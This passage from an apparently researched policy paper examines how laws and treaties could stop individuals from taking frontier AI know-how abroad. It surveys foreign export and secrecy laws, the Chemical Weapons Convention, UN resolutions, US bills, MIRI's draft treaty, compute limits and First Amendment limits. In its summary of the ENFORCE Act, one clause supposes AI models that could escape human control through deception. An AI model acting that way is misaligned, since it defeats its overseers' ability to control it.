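Article 19 of *The Export Control Order 2008* forbids anyone to give technical assistance to a person or place outside the UK if they know, or officials have told them, that it relates to something intended for weapons of mass destruction. The ban covers help with making, maintaining or using "anything" meant for that purpose, even if officials have not listed it. A second paragraph, in *End-use control on technical assistance* (2011), extends the ban to a "United Kingdom person" acting from abroad. That term covers British nationals and companies set up under UK law.

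If a British researcher moved to a foreign laboratory and learned that it was adapting a general-purpose model to design nerve agents, article 19 would require her to get a licence to keep working on it, even though the model is on no control list. Article 19 would not apply if the laboratory only wanted the most capable model in the world.

### Australia, Taiwan and South Korea

Australia passed two laws in 2024. One, the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act, made it an offence for Australians to give foreigners certain help with military items without a permit. The offence resembles ITAR's rule on defense services. The Act was part of a deal that let Australia, the UK and the United States share most defence technology without licences.

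The second law, the Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets Act, followed reports that former Western military pilots were training Chinese forces. It requires many former defence staff to get authorisation before working for a foreign military or government. Other citizens and permanent residents need authorisation only to train a foreign military or government in military tactics or the use of military technology. Work for a few close allies, including the United States, is exempt. The maximum sentence is 20 years, compared with five under the American law on former intelligence staff.

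Like that American law, the Australian one would reach few frontier AI researchers as it stands, because most have never worked in defence. But it shows that a parliament can put a strict rule on people with sensitive past jobs and a lighter one on everybody else. An AI law could likewise put the strict rule on former staff of frontier laboratories.

Taiwan concentrates on protecting listed technologies, including advanced chip-making. Under 2022 amendments to its National Security Act, someone who steals or leaks trade secrets in these fields for China or another foreign power faces five to twelve years in prison. People who work on these technologies with substantial government funding also need permission to travel to mainland China, and this requirement can last for three years after they leave the job. Taiwanese officials can therefore object to a trip before it happens, whereas American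 officials usually learn of a new job abroad only after someone has taken it, if at all.

South Korea relies partly on employers. Its 2022 law on strategic industries lets a company designate key specialists, with their consent, and sign contracts with them that limit their moves to foreign competitors. Leaking a strategic technology abroad carries a prison sentence of at least five years.

Korean courts also enforce ordinary non-compete agreements. In early 2024 a Seoul court barred a former SK Hynix memory-chip researcher from working for the American company Micron until July of that year, with a penalty of 10 million won (about $7,500) for each day he disobeyed. The court did not need proof that he had leaked a secret, so non-compete agreements are a better model for controlling know-how than a law against leaks. Like a trade-secret suit, though, a non-compete agreement works only if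 the employer goes to court.

### China's notice on rare-earth technology

China went furthest towards binding its citizens in a civilian industry. On 9 October 2025 its Ministry of Commerce issued Notice 62, which restricted exports of technology for mining and refining rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, and for making the magnets. The notice treated teaching, consulting, employment and joint research as ways of exporting technology. It also required Chinese citizens and organisations to get a licence before giving "substantive" help to rare-earth mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling abroad.

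Unlike the European rules, this clause applied even when no weapon or military customer was involved. A Chinese engineer who advised an ordinary magnet factory in Texas would have needed permission. Notice 62 exempted public-domain technology and basic research, as American rules often do, but it defined exporting broadly enough to include employment.

This is probably the most useful foreign precedent for AI. China dominates rare-earth refining, and much of the practical knowledge belongs to people who have worked in its plants. The government tried to stop foreign competitors from hiring them. If the clause applied to frontier AI development instead of rare-earth refining, it would cover a Chinese researcher who joined a laboratory in Singapore.

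After a trade truce with the United States, the ministry suspended the notice from 7 November 2025 until 10 November 2026, so there was little time to see whether it worked. An older Chinese ban on exporting some rare-earth technology stayed in force. The United States has since extended the pause on its subsidiaries rule, which was its side of the truce. It is less clear whether China also extended its suspension of Notice 62. If it did not, the notice has applied again since 10 November 2026.

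| Law | Whom it binds | Help it covers | Destinations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 8 | Residents, and anyone helping from inside the EU | Help with listed items for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses | Outside the EU, except some allies | Each member state decides |
| Germany | Germans anywhere, and residents | Help with weapons of mass destruction, military uses and some nuclear or surveillance technology | Outside the EU; military rule only for embargoed countries | Usually up to five years |
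| UK, article 19 | Anyone in the UK, and UK persons abroad | Help with anything meant for weapons of mass destruction | Anywhere outside the UK | Up to ten years |
| Australia, military secrets law | Former defence staff; other citizens and permanent residents for training only | Work for, or military training of, foreign forces and governments | All but a few allies | Up to 20 years |
| Taiwan | People with secrets in listed technologies | Theft or leaks for a foreign power | China and other foreign powers | Five to twelve years |
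| South Korea | People with strategic technology | Leaks abroad; contracts may also limit job moves | Any foreign country | At least five years for leaks |
| China, Notice 62 | Chinese citizens and organisations | Substantive help with rare-earth production | Anywhere abroad | Fines, or prosecution in serious cases |

These laws would leave gaps even if every government applied them to AI. The EU rule would not cover a French researcher who had settled in Singapore, so Singapore would have to cover her as a resident. Governments in a joint project would do better to agree to each bind both their citizens and their residents, as Germany does. Some people would then need two licences, but few could avoid the rules by moving to another country.

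### The chemical weapons treaty

A treaty can oblige governments to bind their citizens. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and has 193 member states, does this in Article VII. Each member must pass criminal laws against the activities the convention prohibits, both on its own territory and by its nationals "anywhere". These activities include helping anyone, "in any way", to develop or make chemical weapons. A chemist who only gives advice on making them can therefore commit a crime under her own country's law, wherever she works.

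Germany's federal government used the same approach in its ordinance on the chemicals that the convention covers (Bundesregierung, 1996). The ordinance bans certain trade in the most dangerous chemicals and the building of certain production plants, both for people in Germany and for Germans acting abroad ("als Deutscher im Ausland").

A treaty on frontier AI could copy Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention almost word for word. The convention's members have renounced chemical weapons altogether, so a chemist cannot claim that she was working for a lawful weapons program in another member state. An AI treaty with a joint project would lack this advantage, because the same training work would be lawful inside the project and a crime outside it. The treaty would therefore have to define the project as carefully as the prohibited work.

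Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been slow to pass the laws it requires. In the early 2020s, more than twenty years after the convention took effect, only about three in five had legislation covering all the main points that its secretariat checks, and a substantial minority had none. Many of the countries with missing or incomplete laws have little chemical industry, so these gaps may be less dangerous than they appear. Similar gaps could be more dangerous for AI, since a covert program needs chips, electricity and a few experts, and its organizers could choose a host country for its weak laws.

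### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council can bind all states, even those that have not joined a relevant treaty. Its Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every state to outlaw attempts by "non-State actors" to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as well as assisting or financing such attempts. States must also maintain export controls on related materials.

Unlike Article VII, the resolution binds countries that have rejected the weapons treaties. But it does not require states to extend their laws to nationals abroad, whereas Article VII does. Its definition of a non-State actor excludes people acting under a state's lawful authority, so a similar resolution on AI would cover a secret laboratory run by a billionaire but not one run by a government, which may be the more likely kind.

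Nearly all states have sent the Council at least one report on what they have done to carry out the resolution. In its 2016 and 2022 reviews, the Council found progress but also many missing laws. The resolution sets no penalty for states that fall behind.

### UN bans on teaching

The Security Council has gone further against two countries. In Resolution 1737 of 2006, it called on states to prevent their nationals, and anyone on their territory, from giving Iranians "specialized teaching or training" in subjects that would help Iran's sensitive nuclear work or its development of nuclear delivery systems. The resolution also required states to block technical assistance connected with prohibited nuclear and missile goods.

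The measures on North Korea are stricter. Resolution 1718, also from 2006, requires states to stop their nationals from giving technical training, advice or services related to certain weapons and other banned items. In Resolution 2270 of 2016, the Council made an earlier appeal about teaching binding and named subjects that could contribute to North Korea's weapons programs. These included "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences", so the rule could already cover some AI teaching.

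States have carried out these duties unevenly. The Netherlands took the Iranian measure seriously and in 2008 barred Iranian nationals from certain university courses and nuclear sites unless they had an exemption. Iranian students and academics sued, and in 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court struck down the rule as unjustified discrimination because the government had not shown why it needed to single out a whole nationality. An AI rule based on the project and the help given, rather than the student's nationality, would be easier to defend.

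Other states did too little to enforce sanctions on North Korea. In 2016 the UN's expert panel on North Korea reported that a UN-linked space-science training centre in India had taught North Korean students for years, including after sanctions began.

Political disputes have since weakened both sets of measures. The Council lifted its earlier Iran sanctions in 2016 under the nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered their return in September 2025, but Russia and China reject that step as invalid. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel, which closed that April. The teaching ban remains binding, but the UN no longer has an independent panel to investigate violations.

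## How would a rule for AI know-how be written?

No country appears to have passed a law that stops its citizens from helping foreign companies build frontier AI for civilian use. Members of Congress have written two bills that would have banned such help or let the Commerce Department restrict it, and a research institute has drafted a treaty. Anyone writing a rule of this kind has to settle six points:

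- which activity it covers, such as all AI work, research on certain topics, or help with very large training runs
- which recipients it covers, such as Chinese companies or everyone outside a joint project
- whom it binds
- what the helper must have known or intended
- what it exempts, such as published research or ordinary teaching
- who can grant a licence, if anyone can

If governments moved frontier development into a joint project, the rule would need to cover a researcher who takes frontier know-how to a laboratory outside the project. It should not cover the many people whose work would make little difference to such a laboratory.

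### A ban on working with China

In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. It would add a section 2742 to the federal criminal code, forbidding US persons to "intentionally conduct" AI research or development inside China. It would also forbid them to do such work outside China for, or with, a Chinese "entity of concern" or a Chinese national who works for one. A second clause would ban transferring information about AI research in similar circumstances.

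Under the bill, the Chinese government is an entity of concern, and so is every Chinese university, research laboratory and company, whether or not it has military links. The bill treats Hong Kong and Macau as part of China. It binds US persons "wherever located or employed" and the companies they control, so it would cover the foreign subsidiaries that the EAR's definition leaves out.

The bill's definition of AI is so broad that it hardly limits the ban. The last part of the definition covers any software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, help with decisions or collect data. In a Lawfare article, *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, Gupta and Reddie (2025) point out that this covers all software in existence. For example, an American who improved a payroll program for a Shanghai hotel would be developing AI under this definition.

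The word "intentionally" gives defendants some protection, but the bill does not specify which parts of the offense must be intentional. Someone might intend to do the research without knowing that an online collaborator worked for a Chinese company. A court would have to decide whether that was a crime.

An individual could be fined up to $1 million and would lose any federal licence, contract, grant or public benefit. A company could be fined up to $100 million. Offenders would also get no federal funding for five years, and the government could sue them for three times the damage they caused. The research ban would carry no prison sentence, although a separate ban on exporting AI technology to China would carry the criminal penalties of existing export law.

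Noncitizens would risk more than citizens. PolicyRisk explains that the bill would make the research offence an "aggravated felony" under immigration law, so noncitizens convicted of it could be deported. A permanent resident who wrote a paper with her old professor in Beijing could be forced to leave the United States, while an American-born co-author would risk only money and federal benefits.

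The bill would also have the Attorney General write regulations to enforce the ban, but it gives no official the power to license exceptions. That would be a serious problem if China joined the joint project, because Americans could not lawfully work there with colleagues employed by the Chinese government. The bill would still allow an American to join a covert program in any other country if no Chinese organisation was involved.

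The bill had no cosponsors when Hawley introduced it, according to Covington, a law firm. WTFVote's page on the bill lists no action since the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee that day. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### A power for the Commerce Department

The ENFORCE Act of 2024 came closer to passing. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it that May, and the committee approved it 43 to 3, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315*. It went no further before that Congress ended.

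The *ENFORCE Act* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, would have let the president control what US persons do, "wherever located", in relation to "covered" AI systems. The Commerce Department could have required a licence for any activity that might support the design, development or use of such a system. The act would have left the details to officials.

The act defined covered systems by what they can do. Covered systems included models that could make weapons of mass destruction much easier to build, attack computer networks automatically, or escape human control through deception. The Commerce Department would have had a year to write its own definition.

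This is nearer to frontier AI than Hawley's definition, but a researcher needs to know whether she is breaking the law before the model exists, when nobody can test its abilities. The act therefore also covered systems that "can reasonably be expected" to develop these abilities, for example because they resemble models that already have them. Cremean objected that this could cover models at an early stage of development, and that the definition might even cover face recognition in airports and shops. The first objection is less persuasive against a control on people, because expert help can matter most before a model works.

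The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) argued that Americans could work in Chinese laboratories on AI capable of advancing bioweapons or hacking American infrastructure, "with no way for BIS to respond". This was an overstatement, because BIS already required a licence for work that an American knew might help a biological weapons program. But BIS did lack a way to respond if the laboratory was commercial and simply wanted the most capable model. The act would have let BIS control Americans' work for that laboratory too, and choose its own limits by topic, size or country.

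### A ban on certain research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for this purpose, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

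- methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase its capabilities or dramatically cut the computing it needs
- ways to train models across scattered sites, or to evade the treaty's limits on training
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- better designs for AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. An international technical body would sort the restricted research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work, which governments would have to stop. Governments also could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research.

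Article IX leaves punishment to each country. A national agency would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules to them and impose penalties severe enough to deter violations. The international body might interview people who used to do restricted research and keep track of where they work.

Article VIII requires each government to prevent prohibited research by "any entity within its jurisdiction", but the draft does not define jurisdiction. The phrase "borders and jurisdictions" in Article I suggests that a country's jurisdiction may extend beyond its borders. Still, nothing in the draft clearly requires a government to apply the ban to its nationals abroad. If an American moved to a country that had refused to sign and did prohibited research there, the host would have no duty to stop her, and the United States could say that she was outside its jurisdiction.

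The commentary on Article VIII considers a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. It relies on each country to stop the part of the work done there, which succeeds only if all three have joined the agreement. The drafters could close this gap by explicitly covering member countries' nationals abroad, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

The head of the technical body could also change the boundaries of the ban immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would create a security risk. A longer change would need the approval of an executive council that at first consists of the United States and China. Quick changes would help the rule keep up with the field, but they could make a researcher's work illegal overnight. National laws would need a way to warn people, and probably a short period in which they could stop without penalty.

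Small differences in wording would change how many people the ban covers. Another version of the text, *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would make models more capable or AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It has no exemption for particular applications. Under it, an engineer who found a cheaper way to run an existing chatbot might be doing restricted research. The other version protects her by including the words "significantly" and "dramatically", but it sets no numerical threshold for either.

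Even a careful researcher may not know in advance whether the ban covers her work. A method invented to train medical models cheaply might also work for general-purpose ones. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) studies how governments could check compliance with a ban like this one. He deliberately does not specify which research it should cover, and notes that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

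For know-how, the bigger problem is that Article VIII misses help that doesn't improve any method. For example, an experienced engineer might use only known methods to find out why a foreign laboratory's training run keeps failing. The draft separately bans very large training runs, so the run itself might be illegal. But if it takes place in a country that has not signed, the draft has no clear rule against the engineer's help.

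### A limit based on computing power

A rule could instead apply when a helper knows that a training run will exceed a certain size. Developers measure size by the number of arithmetic operations, which anyone who knows the hardware can estimate:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a laboratory uses 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days. Each chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and the laboratory achieves 40 percent of that speed. The run will take about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or a 2 followed by 24 zeros. An engineer who works on the run would usually know enough to calculate this, but someone who only prepares the data might not.

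The United States already uses such a limit for investors. The Treasury Department's outbound investment rules, in force since January 2025, restrict American investment in certain Chinese technology companies. Investors must notify the Treasury if the company develops an AI system trained with more than 10²³ operations, and they may not invest if the system is trained with more than 10²⁵, according to the National Law Review. A separate limit applies to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The rules do not stop an American from working at the same company, according to the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

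Congress has since given the program its own statute, and the Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue updated rules, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act codifies and expands outbound investment rules*. Extending the program to employment would be a bigger step, but its standard of knowledge would suit a control on individuals. Under the text in AGORA's *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024), investors are responsible for what they could have learned through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry". Officials look at what the investors asked, what written assurances they sought and whether the company gave evasive answers.

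A researcher with a job offer could likewise ask the employer to state in writing how large the training run would be. If the employer refused, she would have reason to turn the job down or apply for a licence. She would be in a weaker position than an investment fund with lawyers, so the rule ought to protect her if she asked sensible questions and the employer lied.

The Treasury's upper limit of 10²⁵ operations would be too high for this purpose. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model released before Hawley's bill, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a rule with that limit would not have covered an American who helped train it. MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10²⁴ operations, with a lower limit of 10²³ for further training of existing models.

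Any fixed limit would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 3.7 × 10²³ in three years. Officials would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more ordinary companies under the rule.

A limit on large runs also misses small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements to pretraining, the first stage of training, used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100 chips. A researcher could therefore make a valuable discovery for a covert program without going near the limit. Legislators could extend the rule to experiments that she knows are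 meant for a larger run, but the program does not have to tell her about that run.

The same limit would also cover some large models that pose little danger, such as one built only for medical research. According to its *Summary*, MIRI's draft addresses this by letting the technical body approve certain specialised runs.

### A list of approved destinations

An AI rule could use a list of approved countries, as Part 810 does. The list would name the members of a joint project, and people would need a licence to help AI programs in any other country. People could check the list quickly, and governments outside the project would have a reason to join.

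For frontier work, though, the list should name the project and its sites rather than whole countries, and help to any other laboratory should need a licence, even in a member country. A rule that approved help to everyone in a member country would also approve help to a secret laboratory there.

The list would also need to define the work it covered. Otherwise, an American who programmed recommendation software in an unlisted country would need a licence. The drafters would have to borrow a research topic or a computing limit for the definition.

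Even so, a list is much better than treating every foreigner alike. In June 2026 an export-control letter required the maker of the Mythos and Fable models to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to them, anywhere in the world. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the company could not separate users by nationality at short notice, particularly foreigners working legally in the United States, so it switched the models off for everyone. A rule on technical assistance like that letter could stop an American laboratory from letting its foreign staff talk to their colleagues.

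### Four cases

The table applies each design to the Singapore job offer and to three acts that a carelessly written rule might treat as exports of frontier know-how. It assumes a limit of 10²⁴ operations and a national law that applies MIRI's research ban to citizens abroad.

| What an American does | Hawley bill | MIRI's research ban | Computing limit | Approved countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
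| Trains a commercial chatbot in Singapore for a Chinese company | Banned | Restricted only if she improves training methods | Licence if the run is large enough | Licence if Singapore is unlisted or officials treat the employer as Chinese |
| Fixes an open-source library with a Chinese company's engineer | Banned | Usually free | Free | Licence, unless public code is exempt |
| Teaches a graduate course to a class that includes an employee of a Chinese laboratory | Probably banned | Free if she teaches established methods | Free | Licence, unless ordinary teaching is exempt |
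| Tests a Chinese company's new model for dangerous abilities | Banned | Usually free | Free, unless she also helps with further training | Licence |

In Singapore, Hawley's bill and the computing limit would give almost opposite results. The bill would bar her from building even a small chatbot for the Chinese company's customers, because she would be working for an entity of concern, but it would let her train one of the world's largest models for a company owned by Singaporeans. The computing limit would require a licence for the large model but not for the small one, whoever owned the company.

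A rule based on countries would also have to say when a company in Singapore counts as Chinese. One option is the test in the Treasury's investment rules, which count a company based elsewhere as Chinese if Chinese persons hold at least half of its voting shares or board votes. By that test, a Singapore company with ten directors would be Chinese if six were Chinese citizens without American citizenship or permanent residence.

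For the open-source case, suppose the library is PyTorch, a free toolkit for building neural networks. Gupta and Reddie found that engineers at Chinese organisations contribute to PyTorch, so an American who fixes a bug with one of them would be collaborating with an entity of concern. They also argue that, under the bill's separate export ban, publishing code that a Chinese organisation then downloads would count as an export. The computing limit avoids this problem only if it refers to a particular training run, because everyone who improves PyTorch knows that someone will probably use it for a very large one.

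Teaching is harder to classify. Hawley's bill leaves ordinary instruction out of its definition of research, so the professor's lecture would not count as research. However, she might break the ban on transferring information "relating to research" if a student was a Chinese national who worked for a Chinese laboratory. Gupta and Reddie ask whether a university could be guilty of aiding and abetting for having Chinese students who might later go home. MIRI's draft treats teaching as a way to assist prohibited research, but defines that research as improvements, so a course on textbook methods should be safe. American free-speech law might also limit any of these rules.

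A mistaken ban could do the most harm in safety testing. If a Chinese company wants an American expert to check whether its model helps people make biological weapons, other countries benefit if she agrees. Part 810 has a quicker procedure for safety advice to existing reactors, and an AI rule could copy it. The tester could report what the model does and how users might misuse it, but would need a licence to show the company how to train a better one. That boundary would be hard to apply in practice, because developers often fix a dangerous model by training it further.

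### The dispute over how broad the rule should be

Supporters of a broad rule have different aims. Senator Josh Hawley wants to protect American economic superiority by "cutting China off from American ingenuity", according to a statement from his office. McCaul has continued to support wider controls and signed Wyden and Cornyn's August 2026 letter on foreign intelligence agencies, Reuters reported. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence everywhere, including in the United States. They accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that limits on chips alone would fail because better methods would keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs.

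A broad rule is also harder to evade, because a laboratory can describe its work so that it seems to fall just outside a narrow one. A ban that is easy to understand may also deter people whom the government would never catch. Scher expects a criminal ban on frontier research to cut the total effort to roughly 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls this figure informal and speculative, and it assumes an international agreement with credible enforcement. A ban by one country would leave most of the world's researchers free to continue.

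Gupta and Reddie give the fullest case against Hawley's version. They expect Chinese students to avoid American universities if they have to cut ties with their old ones, and the United States would then lose people who often want to stay after graduating. This objection is serious because so many researchers at American institutions earned their first degrees in China. The threat of deportation could also drive out researchers whose know-how the rule is supposed to keep in the country.

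They also report that 19 percent of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author, while 10 percent of Chinese papers have an American one. Every joint paper appears in both countries' totals, so the percentages differ because Chinese researchers publish nearly twice as many papers. The difference doesn't support their inference that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than the reverse. The figures do show that a ban on collaboration would disrupt a good deal of American research.

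Gupta and Reddie also warn that splitting shared software along national lines can help China build its own. Chinese developers already have MindSpore, an alternative to PyTorch that works well with Huawei's chips. Gupta and Reddie describe the government teams that would enforce the bill as "threadbare". Cremean objects to the ENFORCE Act because licences pass through several departments, which could slow early research, and because universities would need them for many foreign students.

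Most of this evidence concerns open code, joint papers and university teaching. A rule could exempt all three and still cover a researcher who privately helps a foreign laboratory with a frontier model. It therefore makes more sense to cover a broad range of recipients than to define AI broadly. Researchers then couldn't avoid the rule by choosing an employer in a different country, and not every programmer would have to apply for a licence.

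### What a narrower rule might say

A law for a world with a joint project could combine the computing limit with the past-job approach that Congress uses for former intelligence staff:

> 1. No US person may, without a licence, give technical assistance with a particular training run that the person knows will exceed 10²⁴ operations.
> 2. No US person who has held a listed post at a frontier laboratory may, without a licence, give technical assistance with training any general-purpose AI model.
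> 3. These rules do not apply to work for the joint project, to openly published research and code, or to ordinary university courses. They also do not apply to safety testing if the person reports it to the licensing office 30 days before starting.

The first rule would cover an engineer who fixes a foreign laboratory's failing training run, even if she uses only published methods. The second would cover even small experiments if they were done by the people most likely to know unpublished methods. The Singapore employee would need a licence to work on any chatbot if she had held a listed post, and otherwise only to work on a very large one.

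This draft would still restrict some harmless work and allow some risky work. A former frontier researcher would have to apply before helping a school build a small tutoring model. A talented newcomer who had never held a listed post could run small experiments for a covert program without breaking the second rule, or the first if the program concealed the larger run. The publication exemption would let a former employee post a secret method online unless trade-secret law or a confidentiality agreement prevented it.

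The licensing office would also be busy. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. If one in ten applied for a single licence each year, the office would receive 500 applications, about fourteen times as many as the Department of Energy received under Part 810 in fiscal year 2019. Officials would have to approve harmless requests within days, because few employers would hold a job open for months and some applicants would start work without waiting.

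## Can the law restrict what a researcher says or teaches?

Technical assistance consists largely of talking and writing, and the US First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. A rule requiring researchers to get a licence before advising a foreign laboratory would face a challenge in court. The Supreme Court has never decided whether an export control on technical advice is constitutional. Its decisions on other kinds of speech, some lower-court rulings and two old government memos suggest that much depends on whether the researcher is working for a particular client or addressing the public.

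Two doctrines make it hard to defend a rule that restricts what a researcher says or teaches. A licence requirement can be a prior restraint, a rule that stops people before they speak, and courts presume prior restraints are invalid. Courts also usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that singles out speech because of its content. The government must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

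### Advice to a foreign company

The leading case on export controls is *United States v. Edler Industries*, which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit decided in 1978. Edler, an American aerospace firm, had agreed to give a French company technical help with a tape-wrapping process. The State Department refused the licences because the export would conflict with American policy. Edler did the work anyway, and the government prosecuted. The firm argued that its advice was speech and that the government could not require a licence for it.

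The judges ordered a new trial but upheld the regulations by reading them narrowly. Under their reading, the rules covered only technical data "significantly and directly related" to specific weapons on the Munitions List. If the information also had peaceful uses, the rules applied only if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer wanted it for the prohibited use. The court held that, read this way, the rules controlled the conduct of helping foreign companies get military equipment and did not interfere with protected speech.

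Three years later, the Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) addressed how far this reasoning went. Theodore Olson, an assistant attorney general, compared Edler to someone who agrees to help rob a bank and supplies the necessary information. The Constitution does not protect that information merely because the helper conveyed it in words. Olson thought the government could likewise require licenses for experts who join with a foreign enterprise to develop sensitive technology. But he thought it generally could not require a license for a university lecturer, or an engineer who discusses theory with foreign friends at home, just because a listener might use the information abroad.

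The buyer's intention makes Edler difficult to apply to AI, because a foreign laboratory may want a very capable model without planning any weapon. Olson wrote in a footnote that there was a "respectable argument" that the government could act even if the foreign company had no present plan to make arms. The argument was that the danger lies in the technical capacity, and plans can change once that capacity exists beyond the reach of American law. This is close to the argument for controlling frontier AI know-how, but Olson did not adopt it as the department's conclusion, and Edler does not go that far.

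### Teaching a terrorist group

The Supreme Court came closest to the question in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A federal statute makes it a crime to give "material support", including "training" and "expert advice or assistance", to foreign groups the government has designated as terrorist. A human rights organisation and others wanted to help two of these groups, the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) in Turkey and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. They planned to teach PKK members to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and to petition the United Nations.

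The court ruled 6–3 that Congress could ban even this. According to the edited opinions in the ICRC's *United States of America, Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the majority reasoned that peaceful help can free up resources for violence and make a group look legitimate, and that the PKK might use negotiations to buy time before new attacks. The majority relied heavily on Congress's finding that such groups are "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution helps them commit more crimes.

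The majority accepted that the government was restricting speech, so the decision is more useful for an AI rule than one that treated the teaching as mere conduct. In *Advising Terrorism*, Margulies (2011) reads the decision as a judgement that limiting these groups' human capital mattered more than the usual dangers of regulating content. But the ban covered only help coordinated with the group, so anyone could still praise the PKK independently. The court said it was not approving a ban on independent speech or on similar support for domestic organisations.

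Justice Breyer, dissenting, would have required proof that the helpers knew their support was significantly likely to advance the group's unlawful terrorist aims. He doubted that lessons in petitioning the UN could be used for violence the way money, food or "computer training" could, so even he treated some technical instruction as more dangerous than political advocacy.

### Could Congress ban work for a named program?

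Suppose governments have agreed to confine frontier AI development to a joint project, and Congress then makes it a crime to give a covert program technical help with frontier training. This rule is probably easiest to defend if it applies only when officials have publicly named the program and the helper knows which program it is.

An engineer who takes a job in a covert program that breaks the agreed limits has joined the enterprise, as Edler did, and her advice helps build what governments want to prevent. The link is much more direct than in *Humanitarian Law Project*, where the government had to argue that lessons in peaceful negotiation might indirectly assist violence. The law would not depend on her opinions, and she would remain free to publish her research, defend the program in a newspaper or campaign against the treaty. A prosecutor might even satisfy Breyer's test, because the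 engineer would know that the program's aim was unlawful.

The engineer's salary has limited legal importance. Olson pointed out in the same memo that authors do not lose their First Amendment rights by charging for their books. Payment is good evidence that she agreed to help a particular client, but a law could also cover an expert who agreed to help for free.

The argument weakens when the client is an ordinary company. A laboratory that makes chatbots and translation software has no violent wing, and most of its work benefits its customers. Congress could not plausibly find that every contribution to such a company assists a crime. To justify a ban, it would need evidence that very capable models are dangerous no matter who builds them, or that a hostile army regularly obtains the company's models. It would also have to explain why the ban covers those particular kinds of help.

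A court can block a ban on services if it restricts too much speech, as happened with sanctions over the International Criminal Court (ICC). In 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions on people involved in the ICC's investigations of Americans and Israelis, and barred Americans from providing services to them. Two human rights researchers sued in Maine, and in July the judge blocked the government from enforcing the ban against their speech-based services. According to JNS's *Court freezes Trump's ICC sanctions on basis of free speech violations*, she found that the ban restricted "substantially more speech than necessary" because it covered any speech-based service to the prosecutor, even one unrelated to the United States or its allies.

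Other judges have ruled similarly. A court that heard the same objection to an earlier version of the sanctions was not persuaded by the government's evidence of a threat to national security, according to Global Sanctions' *US district court judgments on First Amendment freedom of speech rights* (2025). In May 2026 a judge in Washington suspended the sanctions on Francesca Albanese, a UN human rights expert. In the opinion, attached to the ACLU's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), the judge treats the ban as content-based because it restricts speech only if the speech benefits a sanctioned person.

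By that reasoning, a ban on helping a named AI laboratory would also be content-based. The government could still win, but it would have to show that the ban closely fits the danger. A ban on helping with frontier training runs would fit much better than a ban on all work for the laboratory, including work on its payroll software. The breadth of Hawley's bill would therefore be a serious constitutional weakness.

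These rulings are not strong precedents. They are preliminary, and the government appealed the Washington one within two days. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the Maine order protects only the two plaintiffs, both American citizens in the United States. Advice to an international prosecutor is also closer to political speech than advice on training an AI model is.

### When does advice count as conduct?

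The government could try to avoid strict scrutiny by arguing that technical assistance is conduct, as in *Edler*. That became harder in March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a child's sexual orientation or gender identity. A counsellor who only talks to her clients challenged the law, and eight of the nine justices agreed that it regulated her speech. A state cannot turn speech into conduct by calling it a treatment, and professionals have the same First Amendment protection as everyone else.

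The court left an exception for speech closely connected to separately unlawful conduct. That exception again raises a problem with Olson's bank-robber comparison. Robbing a bank is a crime, but a French company breaks no American law by making its own weapons, and neither does a Singapore laboratory by training a model. Olson noticed this problem but decided it did not matter, because the government could control Americans who helped. A court might now be less willing to agree. Government lawyers would have a stronger argument if they conceded that the rule restricts speech and defended it as necessary, as *Humanitarian Law Project* allows.

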